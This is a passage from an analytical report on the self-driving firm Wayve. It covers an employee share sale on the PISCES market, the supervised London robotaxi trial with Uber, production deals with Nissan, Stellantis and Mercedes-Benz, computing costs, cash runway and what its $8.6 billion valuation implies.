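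Wayve described the buyers only as new and existing investors, which makes the price harder to judge. As in the Series D, existing investors had mixed incentives, because a lower price would also reduce the value of the shares they already held. A price 10% lower would have saved the buyers a total of $8.5 million but reduced the value of SoftBank's older shares by about $210 million, though there is no public evidence that SoftBank took part. The price would be better evidence of Wayve's value if new investors bought most of the shares.

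Wayve hasn't disclosed which class of shares the buyers received. If they paid the Series D price for ordinary shares, they must have thought the liquidation preference was worth little, perhaps because they expected a flotation. But companies can convert shares into another class when the shares are sold, so the buyers may not have received ordinary shares.

The employees' decision to sell is weak evidence about the price, even though they know the company well. Many people with most of their wealth in one private company would want to sell some shares even if they expected the price to rise.

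### Other sales under PISCES

Huxford dates the private securities market's first trade to 25 March, in Oxford Science Enterprises, which commercialises research from Oxford University. UKTN's *Wayve completes first-ever private securities market transaction* therefore overstates how new the sale was. Latham & Watkins says more narrowly that Wayve's was the market's first sale of employee equity and the largest PISCES transaction to date.

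Morningstar names the board-game company QPlay as the first to trade, also in March. QPlay probably used another operator's market, because Cavendish counts only one transaction on the London Stock Exchange's market before Wayve's.

Days after Wayve's sale, staff at the savings and investment company Moneybox sold £45 million of shares at a valuation of £800 million. That was 45% more than the £550 million valuation from its last major round in late 2024, according to Grice (2026), in *Moneybox boosts London's Pisces market in ‘milestone’ £45m sale*. Moneybox's staff sold about 5.6% of their company, a much larger part than Wayve's staff did. The price is more informative than Wayve's because it shows that investors would pay considerably more than in the previous round, though it still came from a sale the company arranged.

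In September, the background-checking company Veremark announced a £6 million share sale in which early investors could sell alongside staff. The auction was set for 7 October (Grice, 2026, *London Stock Exchange's Pisces market set to host third tech deal*).

| Company | Auction or sale in 2026 | Sellers | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Science Enterprises | March | Existing shareholders | Below Wayve's $85 million | Not reported |
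| Wayve | July | Current employees | $85 million (£63 million) | $8.6 billion |
| Moneybox | July | Employees | £45 million | £800 million |
| Veremark | October, as planned | Employees and early investors | £6 million | $100 million in its last round |

Smaller and older companies have since tried the PISCES framework. The Wiltshire brewer Wadworth chose a rival market run by Asset Match, where shareholders could submit sell orders until 30 September (Holloway, 2026, *Wadworth PISCES Auction to Open Asset Match's Private Market Debut*). In November the savings app Chip brought small investors who had backed it through crowdfunding to the London Stock Exchange's market (Disrupts, *Chip brings retail crowdfunders to LSE's Private Securities Market*).

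### Whether such sales delay stock market listings

The government promoted PISCES as a "stepping stone" to a stock market listing. But one reason companies list is that staff and early investors need cash, which a private sale can also provide. Ben McMeekin of Sapphire Capital Partners, a venture firm that has invested in QPlay, told Morningstar he wouldn't be surprised if some companies delayed listing as a result. He thought they could then list when it suited the business instead of its shareholders.

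Dan Hirschovits, a partner at the law firm Paul Hastings, told Morningstar that some companies using PISCES have no current plan to list, so a sale needn't lead to a listing. Others plan to list but aren't ready, and PISCES lets their shareholders get cash in the meantime. The two men disagree less than Morningstar's headline suggests, since both expect companies to use PISCES while they remain private.

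Edwin Coe's article warns that if PISCES becomes a permanent substitute for listing, early backers will be able to sell and the pressure to float will disappear. That hasn't happened at Wayve, where the investors sold nothing in July. Venture funds must eventually return money to their own investors, and a few auctions of this size wouldn't raise enough for that. SoftBank's older shares alone are worth about 25 times as much as the whole employee sale.

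Companies also can't issue new shares through PISCES, so it can't replace a listing as a source of new capital. Wayve has been able to stay private mainly because it raised $1.26 billion from investors in 2026 without listing. It had arranged an employee sale in 2024, before PISCES existed, and companies such as Stripe and Revolut have run their own employee sales. The new market probably made a sale easier and more tax-efficient for Wayve's employees without much changing when the company might list.

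As of early December 2026, Wayve does not appear to have announced any plan to list its shares. It publicly explained the July sale as a way to keep and attract specialist staff.

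## What the money is meant to pay for

Wayve says the Series D will speed up its move from research to "scaled commercial deployment". It hasn't published a budget, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $1.2 billion is for engineers, computing or test cars. Only two smaller sums have a narrower stated purpose. The $60 million the chip companies invested in April is for fitting the AI Driver to more kinds of in-car computer, and Uber's conditional $300 million is for robotaxis. Together they make up 23% of the $1.56 billion the round will total if Uber pays in full.

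Wayve's contracts and launch dates are the best guide to how it will spend the rest of the money. The company has promised robotaxis with Uber and driver assistance for three carmakers, and all of these products depend on one driving model that Wayve has to keep training and testing. It plans for its partners to pay for the vehicles, so most of the money should go on salaries and computing for its software.

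### Robotaxis in London

Transport for London (TfL) licensed Wayve's cars for supervised passenger trips at the start of August (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*). Uber confirmed the licences on 5 August and promised a launch within weeks. The first passengers rode on 3 September.

The Wayve service uses ordinary licences for minicabs, which London calls private hire vehicles. Its operator, cars and drivers are all licensed, as London requires. The person behind the wheel is a trained private hire driver with a TfL licence, according to *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London* (Leggett, 2026). The software drives, and the person touches the wheel only if something goes wrong.

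TfL approved up to 15 vehicles for Wayve and Uber's one-year supervised trial, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*, citing the London Assembly's transport committee. The companies would need further approval to remove the safety driver, according to The Next Web's *Uber says it's building "the world's largest platform for autonomous vehicles"*. Neither appears to have announced the driver's removal by early December, so the driver is almost certainly still on board. Without new permission, the drivers will probably stay until the late summer of 2027.

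Passengers who request one of three standard Uber services may get a Wayve car at no extra cost. They can't request one specifically, but they can switch to a conventional ride before it arrives. The cars go anywhere in London except the airports. Wayve (2026) describes them as electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es with extra sensors and a screen that shows passengers the car's planned path.

Uber said that more than 100,000 people had signed up to be early riders. Its autonomous cars elsewhere often make around 25 trips a day each. At that rate, the 15 cars in London would make 375 trips a day and take about nine months to give everyone who signed up one ride. Signing up was free and the rides cost no more than normal ones, so the sign-ups show curiosity but not what people would pay.

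The trial also can't show whether robotaxis are cheaper to run, because each car still has a paid driver and carries equipment that an ordinary minicab doesn't need. It does give Wayve experience with real passengers, including pick-ups, drop-offs and people who change their minds, which the company could not get from test drives with its own staff.

Wayve's long-term plan is for Uber to own and run the robotaxis, but the London trial seems to work differently. The Next Web wrote that Wayve would run the Mustangs, and Uber referred to them as Wayve's vehicles. Whoever owns the cars, they are a small expense. Even at $80,000 each, the top of the range Uber gave for its Lucid robotaxi, 15 cars would cost $1.2 million, or a thousandth of the February round. Drivers, sensors and support staff add to that, and the companies haven't published how they split the costs. The engineering Wayve must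 finish before anyone would let it remove the drivers costs much more.

Wayve also intends to use a different kind of vehicle from the Mach-E, one that a partner carmaker has prepared for Level 4. Ford isn't one of the three carmakers with production deals. If a steering motor or a brake fails, a driver can usually bring the car to a stop, but a driverless car needs a second system that takes over by itself, and it's hard to add one to a finished car. The London trial therefore tests Wayve's software and Uber's service, and the eventual car will still need its own testing.

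Siddartha Khastgir, who leads work on safe autonomy at Warwick Manufacturing Group, welcomed the launch but argued for moving slowly. In the University of Warwick's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026), he recalled telling the London Assembly in June that "no one should simply arrive in London and deploy autonomous technology". A small supervised fleet fits that advice, but it also means Wayve must support the service for at least a year before earning much from it.

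Competition may make a slow schedule harder for Wayve to keep. Waymo plans to offer driverless rides in London from 2027 (Lancefield, 2026, *Wayve agrees deal with UK government to boost self-driving car tech*). Wayve was the first to carry the public, but Waymo could be the first to do so without a driver if it keeps to its date and Wayve's trial runs its full year.

### Tokyo and the cities after it

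Wayve, Uber and Nissan plan a robotaxi pilot in Tokyo, and Nissan showed its prototype for the pilot in March. Tokyo would be a harder test of the business model than London because one of Wayve's carmaker partners is supplying the car. It would also test whether the driving model can handle a city with different signs, road markings and driving habits, although traffic keeps to the left in both Japan and Britain.

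In June, Stellantis (2026) described Wayve and Uber's programme as covering London, Tokyo and ten other cities, starting that year. The London launch was enough to meet that date, so the description doesn't commit the companies to opening in Tokyo in 2026. EconoTimes's 10 November list of Wayve's recent steps towards commercial use included London and the Mercedes-Benz contract but no Tokyo launch. The Tokyo service still doesn't appear to have launched by early December.

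Wayve and Uber haven't published a full timetable for the other ten cities. Uber is also managing many launches with other partners. Across all its partnerships, it had autonomous vehicles in seven cities in August and expected to reach as many as 15 by the end of the year.

### The Level 4 agreement with Stellantis

On 17 June 2026, Stellantis, Wayve and Uber announced a partnership on driverless taxis. Stellantis would design and build the vehicles, with sensors and backup systems already in them. Wayve would supply the driving software, and Uber would put the cars on its network and help run them. The companies named Europe and North America as targets but gave no cities, dates or numbers of vehicles.

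The agreement is only a non-binding memorandum of understanding to "explore" the goal in the headline, to "scale robotaxis globally". It sets out a framework for later contracts to develop and license the technology and to produce and buy the vehicles. Wayve can't count on any income from the partnership until those contracts exist, and Stellantis hasn't committed to a factory schedule. Each company can still work with others on self-driving cars.

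The agreement still gives Wayve a possible source of purpose-built vehicles besides Nissan. If it leads to contracts, Stellantis would presumably pay to develop the vehicle, Wayve would pay to adapt its software, and Uber or its fleet partners would buy the finished cars. Wayve would spend its share early, because the software has to work before anyone orders vehicles in large numbers.

### Driver assistance in cars people can buy

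Wayve's three consumer-car deals have firmer dates than its robotaxi plans outside London. The first is with Nissan, which signed a final production contract in 2025. Nissan will build the AI Driver into the next generation of ProPILOT, its driver-assistance system, in Japan and other markets from fiscal year 2027. The first model is due to be the Elgrand, a large minivan.

Nissan's fiscal year runs from April to March, so the launch could come as late as March 2028 and still meet the target. Wayve said publicly in February that people would be able to buy cars with its software "from 2027". The two statements can both be true, but a Nissan launch in early 2028 would be later than the date Wayve gave.

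In May 2026 Stellantis agreed to add the AI Driver to STLA AutoDrive, its own platform for automated driving. The companies call the result "Level 2++", another label that isn't in the official standard, and describe it as hands-free, supervised driving in cities and on highways. Engineers have started work on Stellantis vehicles, and the first are due in North America in 2028, with other markets later, according to Just Auto. Stellantis intends to use the software across several of its brands, which could eventually put it in a large number of cars, but the company hasn't forecast how many.

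Mercedes-Benz signed its definitive production agreement on 22 September 2026. Business Quarter reported that the companies expect the first customer applications within two years. The software will offer assistance from one address to another, on city streets and highways. Lambert noted that the announcement contained no official automation level, model names or more exact date. The description fits L2+, the level at which Wayve says all its consumer products will start, but Mercedes-Benz hasn't confirmed that label.

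All three launches are due between April 2027 and the end of 2028, so Wayve must prepare its software for three manufacturers at about the same time. The launches share a driving model, but some of the work has to be done separately for each one because the manufacturers put their cameras in different places and use their own computers, and each car steers and brakes differently. The software must also work in every car that leaves the factory, including those with a slightly misaligned camera or a dirty lens.

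Wayve's 2019 test car relied on cameras alone, but Lambert reports that the latest system includes radar, which measures distance and speed directly and works better than cameras in fog. A model can't learn to use radar from old video-only recordings, so adding a new type of sensor requires new driving data and more training.

Carmakers often pay suppliers for engineering before a launch, but it isn't public whether they are paying Wayve. If they aren't, Wayve has to fund that work from its own capital until licence fees begin. No car with its software was on sale to the public by early December 2026.

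The preinstalled package that Qualcomm (2026) announced on 10 March should spare Wayve some of this engineering. Wayve can reuse much of its work on Qualcomm's computer for later customers that choose the same computer. But it risks paying for that work without enough demand, because it has to spend the money before knowing how many carmakers will buy the package.

### Why one driving model needs so much computing

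Wayve uses one learned model for every city and every car, so a large part of its spending goes to data centres. A company that wrote separate rules for each city would spend much of its money on engineers and maps instead.

The first part of that cost is training the foundation model on an enormous collection of recorded driving. That model is too large to run in a car, so Wayve trains a smaller one, the AI Driver, to imitate it, a process called distillation. Versions for different carmakers need further training, and any major improvement to the foundation model can require repeating the later steps.

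Simulation is necessary because recordings can't show what would have happened if the model had driven differently from the human. If a human driver passed a parked van where the model would have braked, the recording can't show whether the car behind would have stopped in time. A simulator can play the scene forward from the model's decision and then vary it by adding rain, a cyclist or a child stepping out. Wayve has built its own model for this kind of work, GAIA, which generates realistic driving video from text descriptions. Generating video also takes a lot of computing.

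Evaluation may be the hardest part to do cheaply, because serious failures are rare. Suppose Wayve wants to show that a model has a serious failure less than once in a million miles. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of driving *n* miles without a failure would be about

e^(−*n* / 1,000,000)

If Wayve's cars averaged one serious failure per million miles, they would have about a 5% chance of driving 3 million miles without one. Wayve would therefore need to drive about 3 million miles without a serious failure to be 95% confident that the rate was lower than that. If each of the 15 London cars drove 100 miles a day, this would take about five and a half years. A data centre running 10,000 simulated cars at 20 miles an hour would cover the same distance in 15 hours.

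If a simulator is unrealistic, for example because its pedestrians are too predictable, the model can pass every simulated test and still fail on a real street. Developers therefore use real driving to check the simulator as well as the car, which is one reason a fleet of 15 is still useful.

Wayve also has to repeat the evaluation for each new version of its model. Retraining an end-to-end model can change its behaviour in any situation, so a version that handles roundabouts better might handle level crossings worse. Silvius Rus, Wayve's senior vice-president of engineering, said in EconoTimes that the company deploys only models that do better than those already on the road. To check this, engineers have to run the old and new models through the same scenarios. With three carmakers, two vehicles each and ten countries, there are already 60 combinations to test.

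Wayve's 2025 tour included 219 cities from which it had no earlier data and another 260 from which it had less than 10 kilometres of driving each, which shows how much preparation a single model can save. Wayve still has to check that the model is safe in each new place, so a single model reduces the cost of preparing for a city more than the cost of testing.

Under an agreement announced in May, Britain's Department for Business and Trade and Wayve will work together on safety assurance, large-scale simulation and fitting self-driving technology into production vehicles, according to *Government and Wayve sign partnership to accelerate Britain's self-driving future*. The agreement is another memorandum of understanding, this one for shared research, and Lancefield's report mentions no government money for Wayve under it.

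### The CoreWeave agreement

On 9 November 2026, CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing for AI, announced a multi-year agreement with Wayve. EconoTimes reported that Wayve will train its foundation models on Nvidia's Blackwell processors in CoreWeave's data centres and use the same service for evaluation and simulation. CoreWeave said Wayve needs the capacity for long training runs and safety evaluations.

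Wayve was already a CoreWeave customer through Weights & Biases, a CoreWeave product that helps engineers record and compare their training experiments (方, 2026, *CoreWeave 擴大 AI 雲端版圖 聯手英國 Wayve 進軍自駕領域*). The new agreement adds access to CoreWeave's computers.

The CoreWeave deal seems to add to Wayve's use of Microsoft's Azure cloud rather than replace it. CoreWeave's *Newsroom* describes Wayve as "expanding" its training and evaluation, and Wayve has not said it is leaving Azure. A second supplier gives Wayve more capacity and a stronger position in price negotiations, even though Microsoft is a shareholder.

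Using two clouds also has drawbacks. Video from more than 70 countries takes up a lot of storage, and copying it between providers is slow and expensive. CoreWeave says one of its programmes saves customers more than $1 million on a typical data migration, which gives some idea of the usual cost. Engineers also have to maintain both systems and decide which jobs to run on each.

The companies haven't disclosed the contract's value, the number of processors, the capacity or any minimum spend, according to 方. CoreWeave has published sizes for some other customers, including $6 billion for the trading firm Jane Street and more than 40,000 processors for the AI developer Poolside. The lack of a figure doesn't necessarily mean that Wayve's contract is small, since CoreWeave's short summaries of its agreements with Meta and Anthropic don't give a size either.

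The number of processors is not known, so the cost could be a minor part of the Series D or one of the largest. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each processor, running 1,000 of them all year would cost about $26 million. Running 10,000 would cost about $263 million, or more than a fifth of the February round every year. A minimum commitment would also matter, because Wayve would owe that money even if its carmakers launched late and it needed less training than planned.

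### Staff and new sites

Wayve has about 1,200 employees but hasn't published a hiring target for the Series D money. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year including taxes and benefits, 100 more engineers would cost $20 million a year. The company could hire several hundred people and spend only a small part of the round on them each year.

Kendall said in May that stronger British capabilities in self-driving would create "thousands of skilled jobs across the supply chain". He was talking about the whole industry, including manufacturing, so the figure doesn't describe Wayve's own plans. The government also spoke of securing jobs, but neither he nor the government said how many would be at Wayve, or by when.

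There are no published figures for new sites either. Wayve's offices in Japan and the Stuttgart area are already close to Nissan and Mercedes-Benz. Engineers who adapt software to a particular car need regular access to prototypes and their designers, so hiring near the carmakers would make sense as the launch dates approach.

### Promises, dates and progress

| Promise | Date given | Position in early December 2026 |
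|---|---|---|
| Public robotaxi trial with Uber in London | 2026 | Under way since 3 September; up to 15 cars, with a safety driver in each |
| Driverless rides in London | None | Further approval needed |
| Robotaxi pilot in Tokyo with Nissan and Uber | Part of a programme starting in 2026 | No sign of a launch |
| Robotaxis with Uber in ten more cities | No full timetable | No sign of a launch |
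| Level 4 vehicles with Stellantis and Uber | None | Non-binding memorandum from June |
| AI Driver in Nissan's ProPILOT, first in the Elgrand | April 2027 to March 2028 | Definitive agreement; not yet on sale |
| AI Driver in Stellantis cars | 2028, North America first | Development under way |
| AI Driver in Mercedes-Benz cars | By September 2028 | Definitive agreement; no models or automation level announced |
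| Ready-made system with Qualcomm | None | On offer to carmakers since March |
| More computing from CoreWeave | Several years from November 2026 | Agreement in place; value and capacity not public |
| More staff and new sites | None | No published targets |

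## Whether the business can justify the price

Wayve's accounts show almost no revenue, so they can't justify a valuation of $8.6 billion. The valuation depends on licence fees from cars that had not gone on sale by early December 2026.

### Revenue, losses and cash

The latest accounts with published figures cover the year to 31 August 2024. Wayve lost £62 million before tax that year and had no material revenue, according to Tech.eu's *Wayve sees leap in headcount to 650, amid expansion into new markets* (2025). City AM's *Wayve: Loss widens at British AI darling* reported that its losses had grown from £23.5 million in 2022 to £41.1 million in 2023.

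| | Year to August 2023 | Year to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | None | Not material |
| Pre-tax loss | £41.1 million | £62 million |
| Cash at the year end | £118 million | £887 million |
| Staff | 202 | 263 |

The cash and staff figures come from CompTrack, and the cash figure is consistent with the reported loss. Wayve's 2024 Series C raised about £837 million, but its cash rose by only £768 million that year. The £69 million difference is close to the £62 million loss. A second table on CompTrack's page lists £142.3 million of revenue and a profit for Wayve, but it looks like placeholder text and contradicts what else is known about the company.

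Wayve filed these accounts in July 2025 and extended its next accounting period to 31 December 2025, according to Companies House's *Filing history for WAYVE TECHNOLOGIES LTD*, so the next accounts cover 16 months. They were due by 30 September 2026, but the press does not seem to have reported their figures by early December. They matter because Wayve had grown to about 650 staff by July 2025, so the 2024 loss is a poor guide to its current spending.

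### How long the new money could last

The Series D raised $1.26 billion, including the April extension but not Uber's conditional money. Wayve lost $84 million in 2024, at about $1.35 to the pound, so the new money would cover 15 years of losses that size.

Wayve now has about 1,200 staff, so its loss per employee gives a better estimate. In 2024 that was about £236,000 ($318,000). If it has stayed the same, Wayve loses about $380 million a year. Computing could increase the loss further, since renting 10,000 more processors all year at an assumed $3 an hour each would add about $263 million.

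| Assumption | Yearly loss | How long $1.26 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Same loss as in 2024 | $84 million | 15 years |
| Same loss per employee, with 1,200 staff | $380 million | 3.3 years |
| The same, plus 10,000 more processors | $645 million | 2 years |

These estimates treat the pre-tax loss as cash spent, which is only roughly right, and leave out any new revenue. They also leave out interest income, which at 4% would be about $50 million in the first year.

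The $380 million estimate could be too high. Kendall said in February 2026 that Wayve still had the "vast majority" of its 2024 round, but with an average of 650 staff and the same loss per employee, it would have spent about a third of that round by then. The Chinese developer WeRide, which has about 3,400 vehicles built for driverless use, lost $116.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *截至2026年6月30日止六个月的中期业绩公告* (2026). That is about $233 million a year, although engineers generally cost less in China than in London or California.

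Wayve also has money left from the $1.05 billion it raised in 2024. If only half of that remained in February, Wayve would have nearly $1.8 billion in total, enough to last until late 2028 even if it spent $645 million a year. By then, all three of its carmaker customers should have launched cars with its software. Wayve therefore probably won't need to raise money before it has sales to show investors, unless the launches slip. It may still need more afterwards, because a new car model takes years to reach its full sales.

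### How many cars would support $8.6 billion

Wayve hasn't published its licence fee, so any estimate of the sales it needs has to assume one. Suppose it charges $500 for each new car with the AI Driver, and investors value the company at ten times its yearly revenue.

cars a year = valuation ÷ (fee × multiple)

$8.6 billion ÷ ($500 × 10) = 1.72 million cars a year

Wayve's revenue would then be $860 million a year. Nissan, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz together sell roughly 10 million vehicles a year, so about one in six would need to carry the software. That is possible only if the carmakers fit it to popular models rather than keep it as an expensive option on a few.

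WeRide shipped about 30,000 of its own driver-assistance systems in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 120,000 a year, even though it had won contracts for more than 30 car models. Wayve would need to sell at about 14 times that rate.

The answer changes a great deal with the two assumptions:

| Fee per car | At 5 times revenue | At 10 times revenue | At 15 times revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 6.88 million cars | 3.44 million | 2.29 million |
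| $500 | 3.44 million | 1.72 million | 1.15 million |
| $1,000 | 1.72 million | 860,000 | 570,000 |

A valuation of ten times revenue is normal only for fast-growing software companies with high profit margins. If Wayve kept 30% of its revenue as profit, that would be about 33 times profit. Investors often value makers of ordinary car parts at less than one year's revenue. If they valued Wayve the same way, it would need revenue of $500 per car from more than 17 million cars a year to justify its valuation, far more cars than its three customers sell.

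Investors who bought shares at the $8.6 billion valuation in February would earn no return if Wayve were worth the same amount in five years. To earn 20% a year, they would need the company to be worth about $21.4 billion by then. With the same fee and multiple, that would require 4.3 million cars a year, even if Wayve issued no more shares.

Robotaxis could reduce the number of consumer cars Wayve needs. If each one drives 50,000 miles a year and Wayve earns 20 cents a mile, again an assumption, each robotaxi would bring in $10,000 a year, as much as 20 new consumer cars. Wayve could then reach $860 million with 1 million consumer cars and 36,000 robotaxis. WeRide, which has been expanding for longer, had just over 1,800 robotaxis worldwide at the end of July.

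### The investors' argument

Wayve's backers argue that licensing lets the company reach this size without buying the cars, which Wayve called "lower capital intensity" in its Series D announcement. A fleet of 36,000 would cost $2.7 billion at $75,000 per car, a price in the middle of the range Uber gave for its Lucid robotaxis. That is more than twice the money raised in the Series D. Under Wayve's plan, Uber and its partners would pay for the fleet.

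Carmakers also pay for the hardware in private cars. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall said the best manufacturers now build mass-market cars with a powerful processor, cameras and radar all round, and sometimes lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Wayve can sell software for cars that already have the equipment to run it.

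The second part of the argument is that one driving model can serve every customer. Kendall said that building a separate neural network for each use would overload the company, so it needs to spread its costs over "one large intelligence". If the model costs $300 million a year to develop, that is $300 a car across 1 million cars, but $60 across 5 million. Wayve would therefore earn little on the first million cars and make most of its profit later.

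More customers could also make the model better. Wayve trains it on recordings from its own cars in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and on data from carmakers and other fleets. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) explains that no single partner supplies enough data to train a good driving model, but that each partner's data improves the model trained on all of it. A new competitor would find this pool of data hard to copy, but the advantage depends on carmakers continuing to share data that also improves their rivals' cars.

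Kendall's best example of speed is a car that Wayve prepared with Nissan. Journalists tried it in Tokyo in September 2025, about four months after Wayve first had access to the vehicle and first drove in the city. But that was a demonstration, and Nissan doesn't plan to sell cars with the software until its 2027 fiscal year, so turning the model into a product will have taken about two years or more.

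Lead investor Eclipse makes a similar case for learning over hand-written rules. Its *Wayve's road to industrial scale* compares the approach to teaching teenagers, who already know most of what they need before their first driving lesson. *British Wayve of Robotaxis*, by outside analysts at Counterpoint Research, describes a model that needs little extra training for each new city as a significant advantage in expanding both robotaxis and driver assistance.

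The business can be expensive to run even when spending on vehicles is low. WeRide also describes its robotaxi model as light on assets, and its revenue grew 73% in the first half of 2026, to $51 million, but it spent $117.6 million on research and development, more than twice its revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products and services, rose from 30.6% to 36.6%. WeRide attributed the increase partly to its high-margin driver-assistance business. That supports the case for selling software to carmakers, but a company has to sell a lot of it to pay for research on that scale.

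### What the 500-city trial measured

On its 2025 tour, the AI-500 Roadshow, Wayve tested the claim that its model works in new places. It drove one model in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan without retraining or adjusting it for any of them.

| Local driving data before the visit | Cities |
|---|---|
| None | 219 |
| Less than 10 kilometres | 260 |
| Less than 100 kilometres | 81 |

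If the groups don't overlap, they add up to 560 cities, and Wayve had less than 10 kilometres of data from 86% of them. Ten kilometres is a single trip across a medium-sized city, so the model can't have memorised the streets.

The tour seems to have become harder as it went on. Wayve had no earlier data from about 13 (14%) of the first 90 cities, so roughly 200 of the 219 completely new cities came later. The early routes already included stormy highways in Montana, farm roads in Italy and narrow back streets in Yokohama.

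The tour is good evidence that Wayve doesn't need a detailed map or special code to start driving in a city. It is weaker evidence that the model can handle anywhere in the world, since Wayve's own cars were already collecting data in all three regions. A German town with no local data still has German road signs, which the model had learned elsewhere.

The tour didn't measure how safe the model is without a supervisor, because a person watched the road throughout and could take over. Wayve also chose the routes. It hasn't published how often the supervisor took over, how many crashes or near misses there were, or how the model compared with a human driver on the same roads.

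Even a perfect record would have left a lot of doubt. The first 90 cities took more than 10,000 hours of driving, or about 200,000 miles at an assumed average of 20 miles an hour. If the supervisors had not needed to prevent any serious failures in that distance, Wayve could have been 95% confident only that such failures happen less than once in about 67,000 miles. At the same number of hours per city, the whole tour would have covered about 1.2 million miles, less than half of the 3 million failure-free miles needed to show a rate below one per million miles with the same confidence.

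The tour is more useful for judging Wayve's first consumer products than for judging its robotaxis. Consumers will also supervise the software, so the tour tested it roughly as they will use it. Carmakers will still want to know how often drivers have to step in, because a system that needs frequent correction will be hard to sell.

### The dispute over safety

Waymo also uses end-to-end AI, but combines it with hand-written rules and maps. "End-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale," the company told Shirouzu. Wayve's vice-president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, replied that rules fail in situations their authors didn't expect, when the safety logic "becomes brittle". Human drivers stay safe, he said, by becoming more cautious when they don't know what will happen next.

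In the Sequoia interview, Kendall argued that combining the two approaches can produce "the worst of both worlds", or add cost and complexity. But he also said Wayve can't just add more data and hope the model's errors disappear, and has to design the system so that engineers can make a sound case for its safety. So both companies accept that a learned model needs some safeguards, but disagree mainly about whether these should include hand-written driving rules and detailed maps.

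So far, Waymo has better evidence that it can run a driverless service. It offers paid rides in about a dozen cities, while Wayve's London cars still carry safety drivers. Waymo's record shows that a combined system can work, but it doesn't rule out that a system like Wayve's could work too.

If Waymo turns out to be right, Wayve could add more rules. General rules, such as never driving through a red light, would cost little to use in many cities. Needing detailed maps would hurt its business much more, because somebody would have to make and update them everywhere its customers sell cars.

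Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called Wayve's system the "most advanced" but said it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". If a Nissan car brakes for no clear reason, engineers need to know whether the fault affects one car or every car with the software. They can often find the instruction responsible in hand-written code, but a learned model's decisions depend on a vast number of adjustable values, so there may be no single part to repair.

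Kendall answers this kind of criticism by saying that engineers now have good tools for studying how such models reason. He thinks it is naive to expect to trace every action of a complex intelligent machine to one line of code. That is a fair point about research, but a carmaker has to explain faults to regulators and customers, and its own engineers need tools they can use. Nissan has still signed a production contract and invested in Wayve, so it evidently thinks the problem is manageable. The greater financial risk is that Nissan's checks take longer than planned and delay Wayve's first sales.

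Philip Koopman, who teaches computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, expects that deploying driverless systems safely across the United States will take at least a decade. He thinks it will probably require innovation, and he regards Wayve's way of handling unusual situations as one of several that may succeed. His estimate covers the whole country, so it doesn't rule out driverless services in selected cities much sooner.

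A long wait for robotaxis would reduce what they add to Wayve's value today. To an investor who wants a 20% annual return, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth about 16 cents now. Supervised driving in consumer cars doesn't depend on Koopman's timetable, so the contracts for it matter more in justifying the price.

Siddartha Khastgir, the safety researcher at Warwick, thinks companies should be able to develop and launch end-to-end systems faster than traditional ones. But he told Reuters, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other." His view supports the investors' argument about speed but does not settle the dispute between Wayve and Waymo. Better evidence would have to come from comparable records of crashes and failures, which Wayve has not published.

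### Competition

Wayve faces competition in London from Waymo, which plans to start driverless rides there in 2027, and from Baidu, which plans to offer rides through Uber.

Wayve's system doesn't need detailed maps, but this advantage is smallest in a city like London. If Waymo runs thousands of cars there, it can spread the cost of mapping over millions of trips. The advantage is greater in smaller cities, where fewer passengers would share that cost, and in private cars, whose owners may drive anywhere. Wayve could lose the London robotaxi market to Waymo and still have a good business with carmakers.

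Tesla is a different kind of competitor because it sells its own cars. Like Wayve, it uses end-to-end AI, but it relies only on cameras, while Wayve's software can work with several kinds of sensor. Tesla may take customers from Nissan, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz, which would reduce the number of cars carrying Wayve's software. But it also gives other carmakers a reason to license a similar system, which Wayve and other companies sell.

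WeRide competes with Wayve more directly. Its latest driver-assistance system also uses a single end-to-end model, and the company has begun testing and adapting it in France, Germany and Japan. Carmakers in those countries could use WeRide's offer to negotiate a lower fee from Wayve. But WeRide is Chinese, and security rules on foreign technology could keep it out of some markets.

Nvidia supplies Wayve, owns part of it and sells competing software. It has also released Alpamayo, an open driving model that other companies can download and adapt. A carmaker with enough engineers could build its own system on Alpamayo instead of licensing Wayve's.

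A carmaker that used an open model would still have to fit it to the car, collect more data, test it and take responsibility for its safety. Few manufacturers have managed that, and Stellantis has abandoned one expensive attempt to develop self-driving cars. Wayve can justify a fee if it does this work better and more cheaply than its customers could.

Alpamayo could hurt Wayve even if no carmaker uses it, because a customer with a credible alternative can demand a lower price. If competition cut the assumed fee from $500 to $250, Wayve would need 3.44 million cars a year to support its valuation, about a third of the vehicles its three carmaker customers sell.
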